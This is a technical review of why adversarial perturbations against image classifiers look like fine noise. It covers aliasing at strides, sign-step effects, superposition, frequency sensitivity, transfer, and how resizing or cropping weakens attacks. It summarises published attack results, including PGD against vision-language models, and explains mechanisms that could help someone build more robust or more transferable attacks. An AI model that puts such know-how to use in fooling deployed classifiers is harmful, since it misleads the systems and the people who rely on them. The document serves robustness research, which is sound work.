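A stride can turn a fine pattern into a coarse one. Suppose a layer keeps only the even-numbered pixels of a row, and an attacker adds 16 to those pixels and subtracts 16 from the odd-numbered ones. The changes average out for a viewer at a normal distance, but the rest of the network receives a row that is uniformly brighter by 16. Other high frequencies also become lower ones. For example, a wave with 100 cycles across 224 pixels comes out of this layer with 12 cycles.

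Filtering before the stride reduces the effect but may not remove it. The three-pixel filter with equal weights turns the alternating pattern into a uniform change one third as large as brightening every pixel by 16 would produce. The gradient 2, 1, 2, 1 shows the same ratio, since it alternates by 0.5 around a mean of 1.5. The gradient alternates because the layer aliases, so an attack that follows the gradient exploits the aliasing without being designed to.

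Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack of this kind by hand, with a budget of 16/255, against a toy system that computes horizontal differences in brightness. They then made ordinary CNNs alias less by blurring the signal before each reduction in resolution. They also shifted the input to the ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, so that at least 60 per cent of the values in each channel get through. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of white-box PGD.

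| l-infinity budget | Ordinary network | Less aliasing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| 2/255 | 11.7% | 61.7% | 74.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 63.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 42.1% |

At 2/255, the changes to the layers recover most of the accuracy that adversarial training does, without training on any perturbed images. At 8/255 they are nearly useless. Reduced aliasing may not explain all of the gain at 2/255, because the altered ReLU also lets more of the signal through unchanged and so makes the network more linear. Blurring alone did much worse on the ResNet-50. On TinyImageNet, with 64-by-64 images, the gain at 2/255 was smaller, from 4.0 to 21.8 per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 66.6 to 48.5 per cent.

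Most other evidence on aliasing is correlational. *Aliasing coincides with CNNs vulnerability towards adversarial attacks* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) found that adversarially trained models reduce resolution more accurately and alias significantly less than ordinary ones. Adversarial training could have lowered both aliasing and vulnerability without either causing the other. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) intervened more directly, by replacing the layer that reduces resolution with an alias-free version. The new layer prevented "catastrophic overfitting", a failure that sometimes occurs in adversarial training with single-step attacks, where the model abruptly loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

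*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021), by contrast, concluded that aliasing did not look like the main weakness the attack used. Roughly half of the frequency components in the intermediate layers it examined were aliased before the attack, and 100 steps of PGD raised that share only slightly. The measure may understate the problem, because it counts aliased components and would miss an attack that put more energy into components that were already aliased. Still, one would expect a larger increase if the perturbation worked mainly by aliasing.

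### What the budget and the sign step do

The optimiser has its own part in this, because nothing in a pixel-space attack favours smooth changes. Write $\hat\delta_k$ for the strength of wave pattern $k$ in the perturbation. With the Fourier transform suitably scaled, Parseval's theorem gives

$$\sum_i \delta_i^2 = \sum_k |\hat\delta_k|^2$$

An l2 budget limits the sum on the left, so it also limits the sum on the right, where every frequency counts equally. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by about $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. The best perturbation of l2 size $\epsilon$ is then

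$$\delta^* = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \hat\delta^*_k = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g_k}{\|g\|_2}$$

The perturbation is a scaled copy of the gradient, so its energy is distributed across frequencies in the same proportions. If 40 per cent of the gradient's energy is in fine detail, then 40 per cent of the perturbation's energy is too.

An attacker could use a budget that weights the energy at each frequency $f$ by $f^2$, which would divide each component of the gradient by $f^2$. If the gradient had equally strong components at 10 and 100 cycles, the perturbation would then have a hundredth of the amplitude at 100 cycles that it has at 10, and a ten-thousandth of the energy. This weighting roughly matches the spectrum of photographs, whose power falls off at about $1/f^2$, but the standard budgets don't include it.

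Under an l-infinity budget, the attack keeps only the sign of each gradient value, which can either remove a high-frequency pattern or isolate it. The gradient 2, 1, 2, 1 becomes +, +, +, +, so the stride pattern disappears and the perturbation is a uniform brightening. If the filter's weights are 1, −1, 1 instead, the gradient is 2, −1, 2, −1, and taking the signs leaves a pure alternation. The perturbation looks like noise only where neighbouring gradients differ in sign, so the checkerboards in gradient magnitude that Olah and colleagues describe need not appear in FGSM noise.

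The sign step also amplifies weak parts of the gradient, because it moves every pixel by the full budget. If eight pixels have gradients 5, 5, 5, 5, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, an l2 step puts 0.04 per cent of its energy into the last four, while a sign step puts half of its energy there. In an example from Olah and colleagues, the steepest descent direction under the l-infinity norm had more high-frequency content than the ordinary gradient.

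Real attacks do not closely follow the one-step theory. For a linear network the gradient is the weights, so the spectra of weights and perturbations should match. Ortega Caro and colleagues measured rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.35 for linear networks and 0.28 to 0.50 for non-linear ones. They suggest this is because a perturbation can succeed using only some of the available directions. The sign step is another likely reason, since it does not preserve the gradient's spectrum even for a linear network.

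### The same pixels through different variables

If the optimiser causes part of the texture, changing the variables it works on should change the texture, even with the network and the objective held fixed. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. Ordinary gradient ascent with step size $\alpha$ moves them by $\alpha g_1$ and $\alpha g_2$. Now write the pixels as

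$$x_1 = s + u_1, \qquad x_2 = s + u_2$$

and optimise $s$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ together. The shared variable $s$ collects both gradients, so $x_1$ moves by $\alpha(2g_1+g_2)$ and $x_2$ by $\alpha(g_1+2g_2)$. If both gradients equal $g$, the pixels move by $3\alpha g$. If they are $g$ and $-g$, the pixels move by only $\alpha g$ in opposite directions. Smooth changes now travel three times as far per step as alternating ones, although $u_1$ and $u_2$ could already reach every possible image without $s$.

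Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, apply this principle at full scale. They write an image as a sum of components with resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, each enlarged to full size. They optimise all the components simultaneously so that the image matches a text description according to CLIP, a model trained to relate images to captions. Optimising the pixels directly produced typical adversarial noise. Averaging over three CLIP models and over random shifts and added pixel noise added some structure. When they also used the multiple resolutions, they got recognisable pictures of volcanoes and city streets in 100 steps, with a power spectrum close to the $1/f^2$ of photographs.

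A trained network's gradient contains enough information to produce a natural-looking picture, but optimising the pixels directly does not produce one. This is good evidence that the network alone does not cause the noise. The evidence is weaker for transfer attacks, because Fort and Whitaker made whole images with no perturbation budget and did not test whether the results fool other classifiers. They also report that the method needed random shifts and pixel noise as well as multiple resolutions. The choice of network still mattered, as some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

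It is also unclear whether changing the variables being optimised changes the final image or only how quickly the optimiser reaches it. Olah and colleagues optimised images as sums of wave patterns, rescaled so that every frequency had equal energy, and got better images sooner. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they gave it exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was only slower. With all other constraints turned off, however, the change of variables did seem to reduce the high-frequency patterns. A transfer attack limited to ten steps stops too early for this distinction to matter. Shaar and colleagues change the variables more radically, by optimising in the latent space of a generative model.

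### Overlapping features and transfer

Gorton and Lewis attribute some of the noise to superposition, in which a layer represents features as overlapping directions. If the directions $\vec f_i$ and $\vec f_j$ overlap, activating feature $i$ by $a_i$ also adds $a_i\langle \vec f_i, \vec f_j\rangle$ to feature $j$. On ordinary images only a few features are active at once, so these spurious additions are small and the network can suppress them with a negative bias.

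An attack can activate many features together. Suppose 100 features each overlap the target feature by 0.1, and the attacker can change their activations by a total l2 norm of 0.5. Putting the whole change into one feature adds 0.05 to the target. Spreading it evenly changes each feature by 0.05 and adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, ten times as much. The best attack is therefore a mixture of many small, unrelated changes, and this can repeat at every layer.

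Gorton and Lewis looked for this mixture in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a list of features with only a few active at a time. In the last of the network's four stages, clean images activated about 126 features on average, and images perturbed by PGD activated about 351. Images perturbed by FGSM activated only 128, so this one-step attack must work differently or do its damage earlier in the network. Random noise of the same size might also activate extra features, so attributing the increase to the attack would require a comparison with such noise.

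Superposition might also explain transfer, though Gorton and Lewis did not test this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which first developed the account, says only that superposition "could arguably predict that adversarial examples transfer", and is tentative about how much superposition contributes to them in practice. One possible reason for transfer is that networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways, so the same mixture interferes with the same target in each.

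Gorton and Lewis's toy models provide a hint of this. When they trained pairs of models on equally sparse data, one ordinarily and one adversarially, both models in a pair arranged their features in strikingly similar ways. The arrangement also affected vulnerability, which fell when features formed opposite pairs. On this account, two networks with different arrangements should share few perturbations, even if they have learned the same features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links adversarial vulnerability to superposition. However, neither the overlaps nor the toy models involve neighbouring pixels, so the account doesn't explain why the noise would favour high frequencies over a flat spectrum.

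### Predictions for cropping and transfer

Patterns that come from strides depend on exact alignment with the pixel grid. If a crop shifts the image by one pixel, the added +16, −16, +16, −16 becomes −16, +16, −16, +16, and a layer that keeps the even-numbered pixels now receives a uniform darkening. A two-pixel shift preserves the original effect. For a ViT with 16-pixel patches, only shifts by multiples of 16 keep the alignment. If this view is right, small crops can weaken or even reverse a perturbation without any loss of fine detail. Resizing should have a similar effect because it changes the pattern's period.

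In the cropping experiment by Crawford and colleagues, only the perturbations built not to transfer lost most of their effect. Those from ordinary PGD kept almost all of it. But the network had trained on such crops and may have learned to be less sensitive to alignment.

On this view, transfer should depend more on how similar the networks' layers are than on how similar their training data is. A perturbation should work best on networks with the same filter sizes and strides, worse on other CNNs, and worst on ViTs. Some published results follow this order. In the comparison by Shaar and colleagues, the pixel-space attack GI-FGSM, run at 16/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate, had success rates of 65.0 per cent on a ResNet-152 and 49.2 per cent on Inception-v3. On a ViT with 16-pixel patches, its success rate was only 15.7 per cent, not far above the study's no-attack average of 10.2 per cent.

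One result in the same comparison fits the stride explanation poorly. GI-FGSM reached 72.0 per cent on VGG-16, more than on the ResNet-152. A ResNet-152 reduces resolution in the same way as a ResNet-50, starting with a seven-pixel filter and a stride of 2, whereas VGG-16 uses three-pixel filters without strides and reduces resolution by pooling. VGG-16 may be easier to fool, but a pattern that depended on the surrogate's strides should still have lost much of its effect there.

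### If the noise were only a by-product

Transfer is the main difficulty for this view. If the noise were only a trace of one network's layers and one optimiser's path, it should have little effect on other networks, but it often causes them to misclassify images. Lindqvist (2021) set out to show in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* that transfer is weaker than researchers assume, and still found a good deal of it. The transfer rate was the share of ImageNet images that the target model got wrong, among those that the surrogate classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. With seven steps of PGD at 8/255, perturbations from a ResNet-50 had a transfer rate of 42 per cent on VGG19 and 36 per cent on Inception-v3. Perturbations from VGG19 had rates of 31 per cent on the ResNet-50 and 34 per cent on Inception-v3.

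These figures include images that the target model would have misclassified anyway, though probably few of them, at least for the pair VGG19 and Inception-v3. The Carlini–Wagner attack under the l2 norm, which is designed to find the smallest sufficient change, had a rate of only 6 per cent on the same pair, so few of the images can have been misclassified already. Perturbations from Inception-v3 transferred poorly, at 19 per cent to VGG19 and 14 per cent to the ResNet-50 under PGD of equivalent size. Lindqvist thus found partial transfer between CNNs, which depended strongly on the attack and the surrogate. If the noise were purely a by-product of the network and the optimiser, there would be almost no transfer.

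If CNNs share many by-products because they all slide small filters over the image, that would explain why transfer is partial and why it weakens on ViTs. Two earlier findings are hard to explain this way. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, transfer depended on how the networks had been trained, even when their layers were identical. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that a new network can learn to classify clean photographs from perturbations. A mark left by strides or by the sign step carries no information about what a cat looks like, so at least part of the perturbation has to come from what the original network learned. The hidden-signal experiment by Ortega Caro and colleagues suggests how data and architecture can both contribute, with the data supplying the useful detail and small shared filters making a CNN much more likely to pick up the fine part of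 it.

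## The view that the noise has no fixed frequency

Both explanations so far are accounts of why adversarial noise is fine-grained. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) dispute the premise that it is. They argue that the frequency of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset and is not inherently high or low.

Maiya and colleagues say that researchers assumed perturbations must be high-frequency because people can't see them, then took the early success of blurring and JPEG compression as confirmation, since both defences remove fine detail. They object that most of these experiments used CIFAR-10, and that the defences look much less effective on ImageNet. They add that removing the low frequencies instead can't be a fair test, because it also removes much of what identifies the object.

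### Energy, harm and sensitivity

"The frequency of a perturbation" can mean the frequencies where its energy lies, the frequencies that cause the error, or the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. Papers often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another.

For example, suppose a surrogate and a target model are both linear and images have three frequency bands. A model's sensitivity to a band is the change in its score per unit of change in that band. The attacker takes one l2 step on the surrogate, so the perturbation is proportional to the surrogate's sensitivities.

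| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's sensitivity, and size of the perturbation | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Share of the perturbation's energy | 3.8% | 34.6% | 61.5% |
| Target model's sensitivity | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Harm to the target model (size × sensitivity) | 5 | 9 | 4 |

Most of the perturbation's energy is in the high band, but the middle band does the most harm to the target model, and the target model is most sensitive to the low band. On the surrogate, the harm would be 1, 9 and 16 for the low, middle and high bands, so all three measures would be highest in the high band. They would agree because the model is linear, the step follows the gradient exactly, and the gradient comes from the model being attacked. Real attacks usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

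Counting errors can again hide differences in how much each frequency band moves the target model's score. If the model errs whenever its score moves by 4 or more, and each of the three bands moves it at least that much by itself, testing the bands one at a time would make them look equally harmful.

### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and image size

Maiya and colleagues ran PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, mostly ResNet-18s, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet and TinyImageNet. They then measured how strongly each network's largest output responded to each frequency in the perturbation. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks responded mostly to high frequencies, while ordinary ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks already responded mostly to low and middle frequencies.

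They also confined attacks to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did more damage to the ordinary network, and low-frequency attacks to the adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, both kinds of network showed the same overall trend. In another experiment, they randomly removed 90 per cent of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images and tested the networks on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on TinyImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet.

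This is good evidence that the datasets differ, but it concerns how sensitive models are to each frequency and how much they rely on it, not the energy of the perturbations. Maiya and colleagues treat a model's response to each frequency as proportional to the perturbation's content at that frequency. This holds for a single l2 step but not for a sign step, which they note turns some low-frequency information into high-frequency information.

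Image size complicates the comparison because a pattern with 10 cycles across the picture is at 63 per cent of the Nyquist frequency in a 32-pixel image, but at only 9 per cent in a 224-pixel one. The same outline of a dog can therefore count as fairly high-frequency in CIFAR-10 and low-frequency in ImageNet.

Image size doesn't seem to explain everything, though. Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, retrained the networks and saw similar behaviour. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* provides an even cleaner comparison, measuring sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the loss gradient. CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, both use 32-by-32 images, but ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those trained on SVHN were most sensitive to low ones. ImageNet networks were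 sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its perturbations, generated with 20 steps of PGD, suggested that a standard ImageNet ViT relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The perturbation budgets also differed, at 4/255 and 8/255, so the dataset alone may not explain the result.

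### Where the energy lies

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* describes the PGD perturbations of an ordinarily trained network as more concentrated at high frequencies than natural images are, but a figure caption describes them as spread uniformly across frequencies. Both descriptions can be true because the power of natural images falls off steeply with frequency, so even a perfectly flat spectrum has a far larger share of high-frequency power than a natural image does. Papers in this literature often use "high-frequency" only in this relative sense.

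How researchers calculate the spectrum also affects where the power appears to lie. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, measured PGD perturbations of ImageNet CNNs at 4/255 and found that power rose towards the high frequencies. However, they summed the power in each frequency ring instead of averaging it, so even a flat spectrum would appear to rise, because the outer rings are larger.

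In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used wavelet packets, which split an image into a low-frequency band (a) and a high-frequency band (d), then split each band again in the same way. In every band they computed the cosine similarity between the clean and the attacked image, where 1 means no change in direction and lower values mean more disturbance. Three rounds of splitting gave eight bands, and the greatest disturbance was in those labelled daa and dad. Their abstract places this disturbance in the "high-frequency components of low-frequency bands", but their conclusion places it in the lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands.

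The conclusion's reading of the labels fits the numbers better. The average similarity for the whole high band is 0.78, between those for da (0.68) and dd (0.82), as expected if these are its two halves. However, "lower-frequency" is misleading here. Each split also discards every second value, and in a high band the resulting aliasing reverses the order of the frequencies, so the next split labels the finest pattern "low". Sorted by true frequency, the eight bands have the following averages over FGSM and PGD, three datasets and four CNNs.

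| Share of the Nyquist frequency | Label | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/8 | aaa | 0.9996 |
| 1/8 to 2/8 | aad | 0.9713 |
| 2/8 to 3/8 | add | 0.9385 |
| 3/8 to 4/8 | ada | 0.8994 |
| 4/8 to 5/8 | dda | 0.8506 |
| 5/8 to 6/8 | ddd | 0.7702 |
| 6/8 to 7/8 | dad | 0.6915 |
| 7/8 to 1 | daa | 0.6473 |

The similarity falls at every step, so the apparent oddity is probably an effect of the labelling. The fall also doesn't prove that the perturbations have most of their energy at the highest frequencies, because a flat perturbation added to a photograph would produce a similar decline. If unrelated noise of energy 1 enters a band where the image has energy 1,000, the similarity is 0.9995, but if the image has energy 1 in that band, the similarity is 0.71.

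The norm could also change the spectrum. If the gradient is a smooth wave with 10 cycles across the image, an l2 step preserves its shape. The sign step turns it into a square wave, with about 81 per cent of its energy at 10 cycles, 9 per cent at 30 and the rest at higher frequencies. But Shao and colleagues got very similar spectra from PGD under both norms, from one-step FGSM, and at budgets of 3/255 to 5/255. Perhaps the gradients of ordinary ImageNet CNNs already contain such a broad mixture of frequencies that the sign step barely changes the spectrum.

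The noise's frequency content differs more clearly between pixel-space and latent-space attacks. In a sample of 100 images, Shaar and colleagues found that pixel-space attacks had a larger share of their energy at middle and high frequencies than the group's latent-space attack did. This supports their description of pixel-space noise as texture-like, at least for the attacks they compared.

### Which part does the harm

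A more direct test filters only the perturbation and leaves the photograph intact, which avoids Maiya and colleagues' objection to filtering whole images. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* runs this test on ResNet-18s attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. It keeps only the low or only the high frequencies of a finished perturbation, adds them to the clean image and records the accuracy. A wider filter lets more of the perturbation through.

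For ordinary networks, both low and high frequencies could do harm: accuracy fell almost to zero as the filter widened from either end of the spectrum. With filters of equal width, high frequencies did more damage on CIFAR-10, while low frequencies did more on Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten. The CIFAR-100 result is hard to predict from sensitivity, because gradient measurements in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* place the sensitivity of both CIFAR datasets' networks at high frequencies. The two studies used different networks, so the difference between harm and sensitivity may not fully explain the conflict.

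Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, reach a different conclusion for CNNs. They removed high frequencies from the whole attacked image, photograph and perturbation together. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ordinary CNNs under PGD at 8/255 rose as they let more frequencies through, peaked at around 40 per cent and then dropped to zero. Clean and attacked images gave almost the same accuracy when only the lowest frequencies were left. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and with three other attacks, and concluded that the middle and high frequencies do the harm in CNNs. For ViTs, they found that the low and middle frequencies matter more.

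However, in the 2023 spectral study's filtering test, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified only 1.5 per cent of clean Tiny ImageNet images correctly after heavy low-pass filtering. A low-frequency perturbation had little accuracy left to reduce, so the small gap between clean and attacked images is weak evidence that the low-frequency part is harmless. Chen and colleagues also ran a better test on CIFAR-10, combining the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of the clean one. Accuracy declined gradually as they took more frequencies from the attacked image, with no sharp boundary between harmless and harmful ones.

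Filtering tests a finished perturbation, but an attacker who knows that only one band is available can put the whole perturbation budget there. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD at 8/255 against vision-language models, which answer questions about images, had a success rate of 79 per cent with low frequencies alone and 82 per cent with high frequencies alone. The black-box attack by Zhang and colleagues worked best in the band that FGSM and PGD had disturbed least. Against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 95.5 per cent of images using only the lowest of the eight bands, and on 63.7 per cent using only the highest.

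### Training moves the spectrum

The heat maps in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* show a network's sensitivity to one wave pattern at a time. On CIFAR-10, each wave had an l2 norm of 4, so its largest change to a colour value was at least 18/255, more than twice the usual adversarial budget. An ordinarily trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. When random noise was limited to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one.

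The ImageNet heat map for an ordinary ResNet-50 looked similar, with high error rates outside a small central area. However, the map covers only frequencies up to about 31 cycles per image in each direction, little more than a quarter of the Nyquist frequency. Sensitivity across these frequencies is compatible with the low-to-middle range that Maiya and colleagues report.

PGD perturbations shifted in frequency in the same direction as the networks' sensitivity, and those for the adversarially trained network had a spectrum resembling that of natural images. Maiya and colleagues caution against saying that adversarial training always shifts a model from high frequencies to low ones, since ImageNet models are already sensitive to lower frequencies before adversarial training. They seem right about the starting point, but in the gradient measurements, adversarially trained networks were most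 sensitive to low frequencies on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the shift appears to differ between datasets mainly in size.

Moving a model towards low frequencies does not make it robust. The 2023 spectral study trained a second ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images without their high frequencies and compared it with an ordinary and an adversarially trained one:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Trained on low frequencies | Adversarially trained |
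|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.4% | 92.0% | 82.0% |
| Clean images, heavily low-pass filtered | 17.9% | 45.3% | 57.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.05% | 51.7% |

The perturbations for the network trained on low frequencies were concentrated at those same frequencies, and their spectrum showed the square outline of the filter. Shao and colleagues found much the same on ImageNet, where training that strongly favoured low frequencies improved robustness only modestly.

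The gradient study changed sensitivity in another way, by adding a training penalty for responding to unwanted frequencies. PGD perturbations then matched the new sensitivity. For example, perturbations computed on networks trained to rely on middle frequencies were concentrated in those frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the networks steered towards low, middle and high frequencies had clean accuracies of 87.1, 90.6 and 93.5 per cent, compared with 94.9 per cent for ordinary training. The change in the perturbations is the strongest evidence that adversarial noise has no fixed spectrum, because the images and the architecture stayed the same.

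### What the other two views can absorb

The data view is consistent with most of this. If models learn whatever predicts the label, different datasets should lead to different sensitivities. The Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues also predicts that adversarial training reduces reliance on fragile detail, and the high accuracies of the steered networks suggest that CIFAR-10 contains useful patterns in every band. The formal definition of a non-robust feature can stay the same, but the word "fine" has to go, because a network that never saw fine detail in training was just as vulnerable as an ordinary one.

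The network view is harder to defend, because the spectrum changed a lot after adversarial training even though strides, filter widths and the sign step stayed the same. These factors can at most have a secondary influence on the spectrum, which depends largely on what the network has learned. This weaker version of the view is consistent with the hidden-signal experiment of Ortega Caro and colleagues and with differences in sensitivity between architectures trained on ImageNet.

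The view that the noise has no fixed frequency is more a description than an explanation. Under this view, a perturbation follows the model's sensitivity, but explaining that sensitivity still requires looking at the data, the layers or both. If it is right, resampling that removes fine detail should weaken perturbations from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network more than those from an adversarially trained one.

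The view suggests that a perturbation transfers less well when the surrogate and the target model are sensitive to different frequencies, whatever the reason. In the three-band example, the surrogate's perturbation moves the target model's score by 18, while one of the same l2 size computed on the target model would move it by about 30. But matching frequencies do not guarantee transfer. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one ResNet-18 and left others with the same architecture and training data almost unaffected. Those networks presumably had similar frequency sensitivity, so they must have differed in the particular patterns they were sensitive to within each band.

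## What resizing and cropping do to a perturbation

Resizing and cropping can make a perturbation less effective. Resizing usually weakens its fine patterns by averaging neighbouring pixels, and also shifts them so that they line up differently with the network's strides or patches. A plain crop also shifts the perturbation and cuts off its edges, but leaves the remaining values unchanged.

### How averaging weakens fine patterns

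Suppose one row of a perturbation is a wave with $f$ cycles per pixel. Averaging each value with its right-hand neighbour gives

$$\frac{\cos(2\pi f x)+\cos(2\pi f(x+1))}{2}=\cos(\pi f)\,\cos\left(2\pi f\left(x+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

Averaging each pair of adjacent pixels preserves a wave's frequency, $f$ cycles per pixel, but multiplies its height by $\cos(\pi f)$. A pattern that alternates every pixel has $f=1/2$, so it disappears because each +16 cancels a neighbouring −16. A wave with a period of 32 pixels keeps 99.5 per cent of its height.

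A program can halve an image by averaging pairs of pixels or by keeping every second one. Averaging reduces the alternating pattern to zeros, while keeping every second pixel turns it into a uniform brightening, as a strided layer does. The surviving perturbation therefore depends on the resampling kernel, the rule for computing new pixels from old ones. Uniform brightening probably fools few classifiers, so this attack may fail either way, but a more complicated fine pattern could turn into a coarse one that still fools them.

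Software libraries resize images differently by default. According to *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), TensorFlow and OpenCV were open to attacks that exploit aliasing unless the user changed the settings. scikit-image smoothed images before shrinking them, and Pillow shrank them in several steps, which made such attacks harder. Researchers who test the same perturbation on the same model could therefore get different results if they resize with different libraries.

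How much of a perturbation survives also depends on how far the image is shrunk. If the perturbation has a flat spectrum and an ideal kernel removes only the frequencies that the smaller image cannot represent, shrinking from 256 to 224 pixels keeps seven eighths of the frequency range in each direction, and so about 77 per cent of the energy. Shrinking from 299 to 224 pixels keeps 56 per cent, and from 1,024 to 224 only 5 per cent. If an attack fails after shrinking from 256 to 224, weakening is unlikely to be the whole reason, unless nearly all the perturbation's energy lies close to the Nyquist frequency.

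Simple kernels give messier results. When linear interpolation without extra smoothing shrinks a row from 256 to 224 pixels, the alternating pattern of +16 and −16 becomes

$$13.7,\ -9.1,\ 4.6,\ 0,\ -4.6,\ 9.1,\ -13.7,\ 13.7,\ -9.1,\ \dots$$

About a third of the perturbation's energy remains. The pattern fades to zero and recovers every seven pixels, and its sign relative to the pixel grid flips at each zero. A layer that keeps every second pixel would receive brighter pixels in one stretch of the row and darker pixels in the next.

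### How a shift changes the pattern

Cropping one column from the left edge moves every remaining pixel one place to the left without changing its value. The correlation between a wave of frequency $f$ cycles per pixel and a copy shifted by $d$ pixels is $\cos(2\pi f d)$, where 1 means the two match and −1 means the copy has the opposite sign at every pixel.

| Period of the wave | Height left after averaging two pixels | Correlation after a 1-pixel shift | Correlation after a 16-pixel shift |
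|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0% | −1 | 1 |
| 4 pixels | 70.7% | 0 | 1 |
| 8 pixels | 92.4% | 0.71 | 1 |
| 32 pixels | 99.5% | 0.98 | −1 |

By this measure, a 16-pixel shift reverses even the coarse wave. But the photograph moves along with the perturbation, so the shift weakens the attack only if the network processes positions differently. Strides, patches and image borders all cause it to do so.

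*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with max pooling over pairs of pixels. The row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is shifted by one pixel before pooling, it becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, and the pattern disappears. If the layer smooths its values before discarding half of them, the original row gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives a constant 0.75. These outputs are closer but still not equal.

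A two-pixel shift would move the pooled values by one place without changing them. Each further halving of the resolution doubles the smallest shift that preserves the pattern, as Zhang confirmed inside a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. After five halvings, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels preserve the alignment at every layer.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how small shifts affect the classification of photographs with no adversarial perturbation. When they moved a crop diagonally by one pixel, the top answer changed for 5 to 14 per cent of ImageNet images, depending on the version of VGG-16, ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. When they shrank the photographs and moved them by one pixel on a black background, it changed for 11 to 29 per cent. The strides in Inception-ResNet-v2 combine to a factor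 of 60, so they expected exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

If a one-pixel shift can change the answer for a clean photograph, it could easily disturb a perturbation fitted to exact pixel positions. Training on random crops may not prevent this. Azulay and Weiss argue that it teaches invariance only for images similar to those in the training set. But the answer stayed the same for most of their clean images, and a strong perturbation may also survive a shift, as in the cropping test by Crawford and colleagues.

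### Shifts by a whole stride or patch

A shift by a whole stride or patch keeps the perturbation aligned with the network's grid. After a shift of 16 pixels, a ViT with 16-pixel patches gets the same patches in new positions, except at the border.

The usual centre crop from 256 to 224 pixels removes 16 pixels from each side. That is one whole patch for a ViT with 16-pixel patches, but only half the combined stride of 32 in a ResNet-50. The crop would therefore misalign only the ResNet's last reduction in resolution.

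Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) ran the closest test of this for ViTs in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* They compared two DeiTs (ViTs trained only on ImageNet) with two ResNets trained the same way. In each image, they replaced one 16-by-16 patch with adversarial pixels of any value, then moved the finished patch sideways. The table gives the share of images that each model misclassified, counting only images that both models in a pair originally classified correctly.

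| Model | Moved 1 pixel | Moved 16 pixels | Moved 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 2.54% | 29.15% | 18.19% |
| DeiT-small | 0.27% | 8.43% | 4.26% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22% | 0.46% | 0.56% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.06% | 0.31% | 0.48% |

Alignment matters for the DeiTs, but a realigned patch still loses some of its effect. In the main comparison by Gu and colleagues, an unmoved patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5 per cent of images, so their description of a realigned patch as "highly effective" is generous for that model. An unmoved patch fooled the ResNet-50 on 30.6 per cent of images, and shifting it by 32 pixels, the network's combined stride, removed nearly all of that effect.

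The photograph stayed in place while the patch moved, so the patch landed on different content. A crop moves both together, so it could leave more of the attack intact. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also found that perturbations made for the centre patch of an image did more harm when moved to neighbouring patches than to distant ones.

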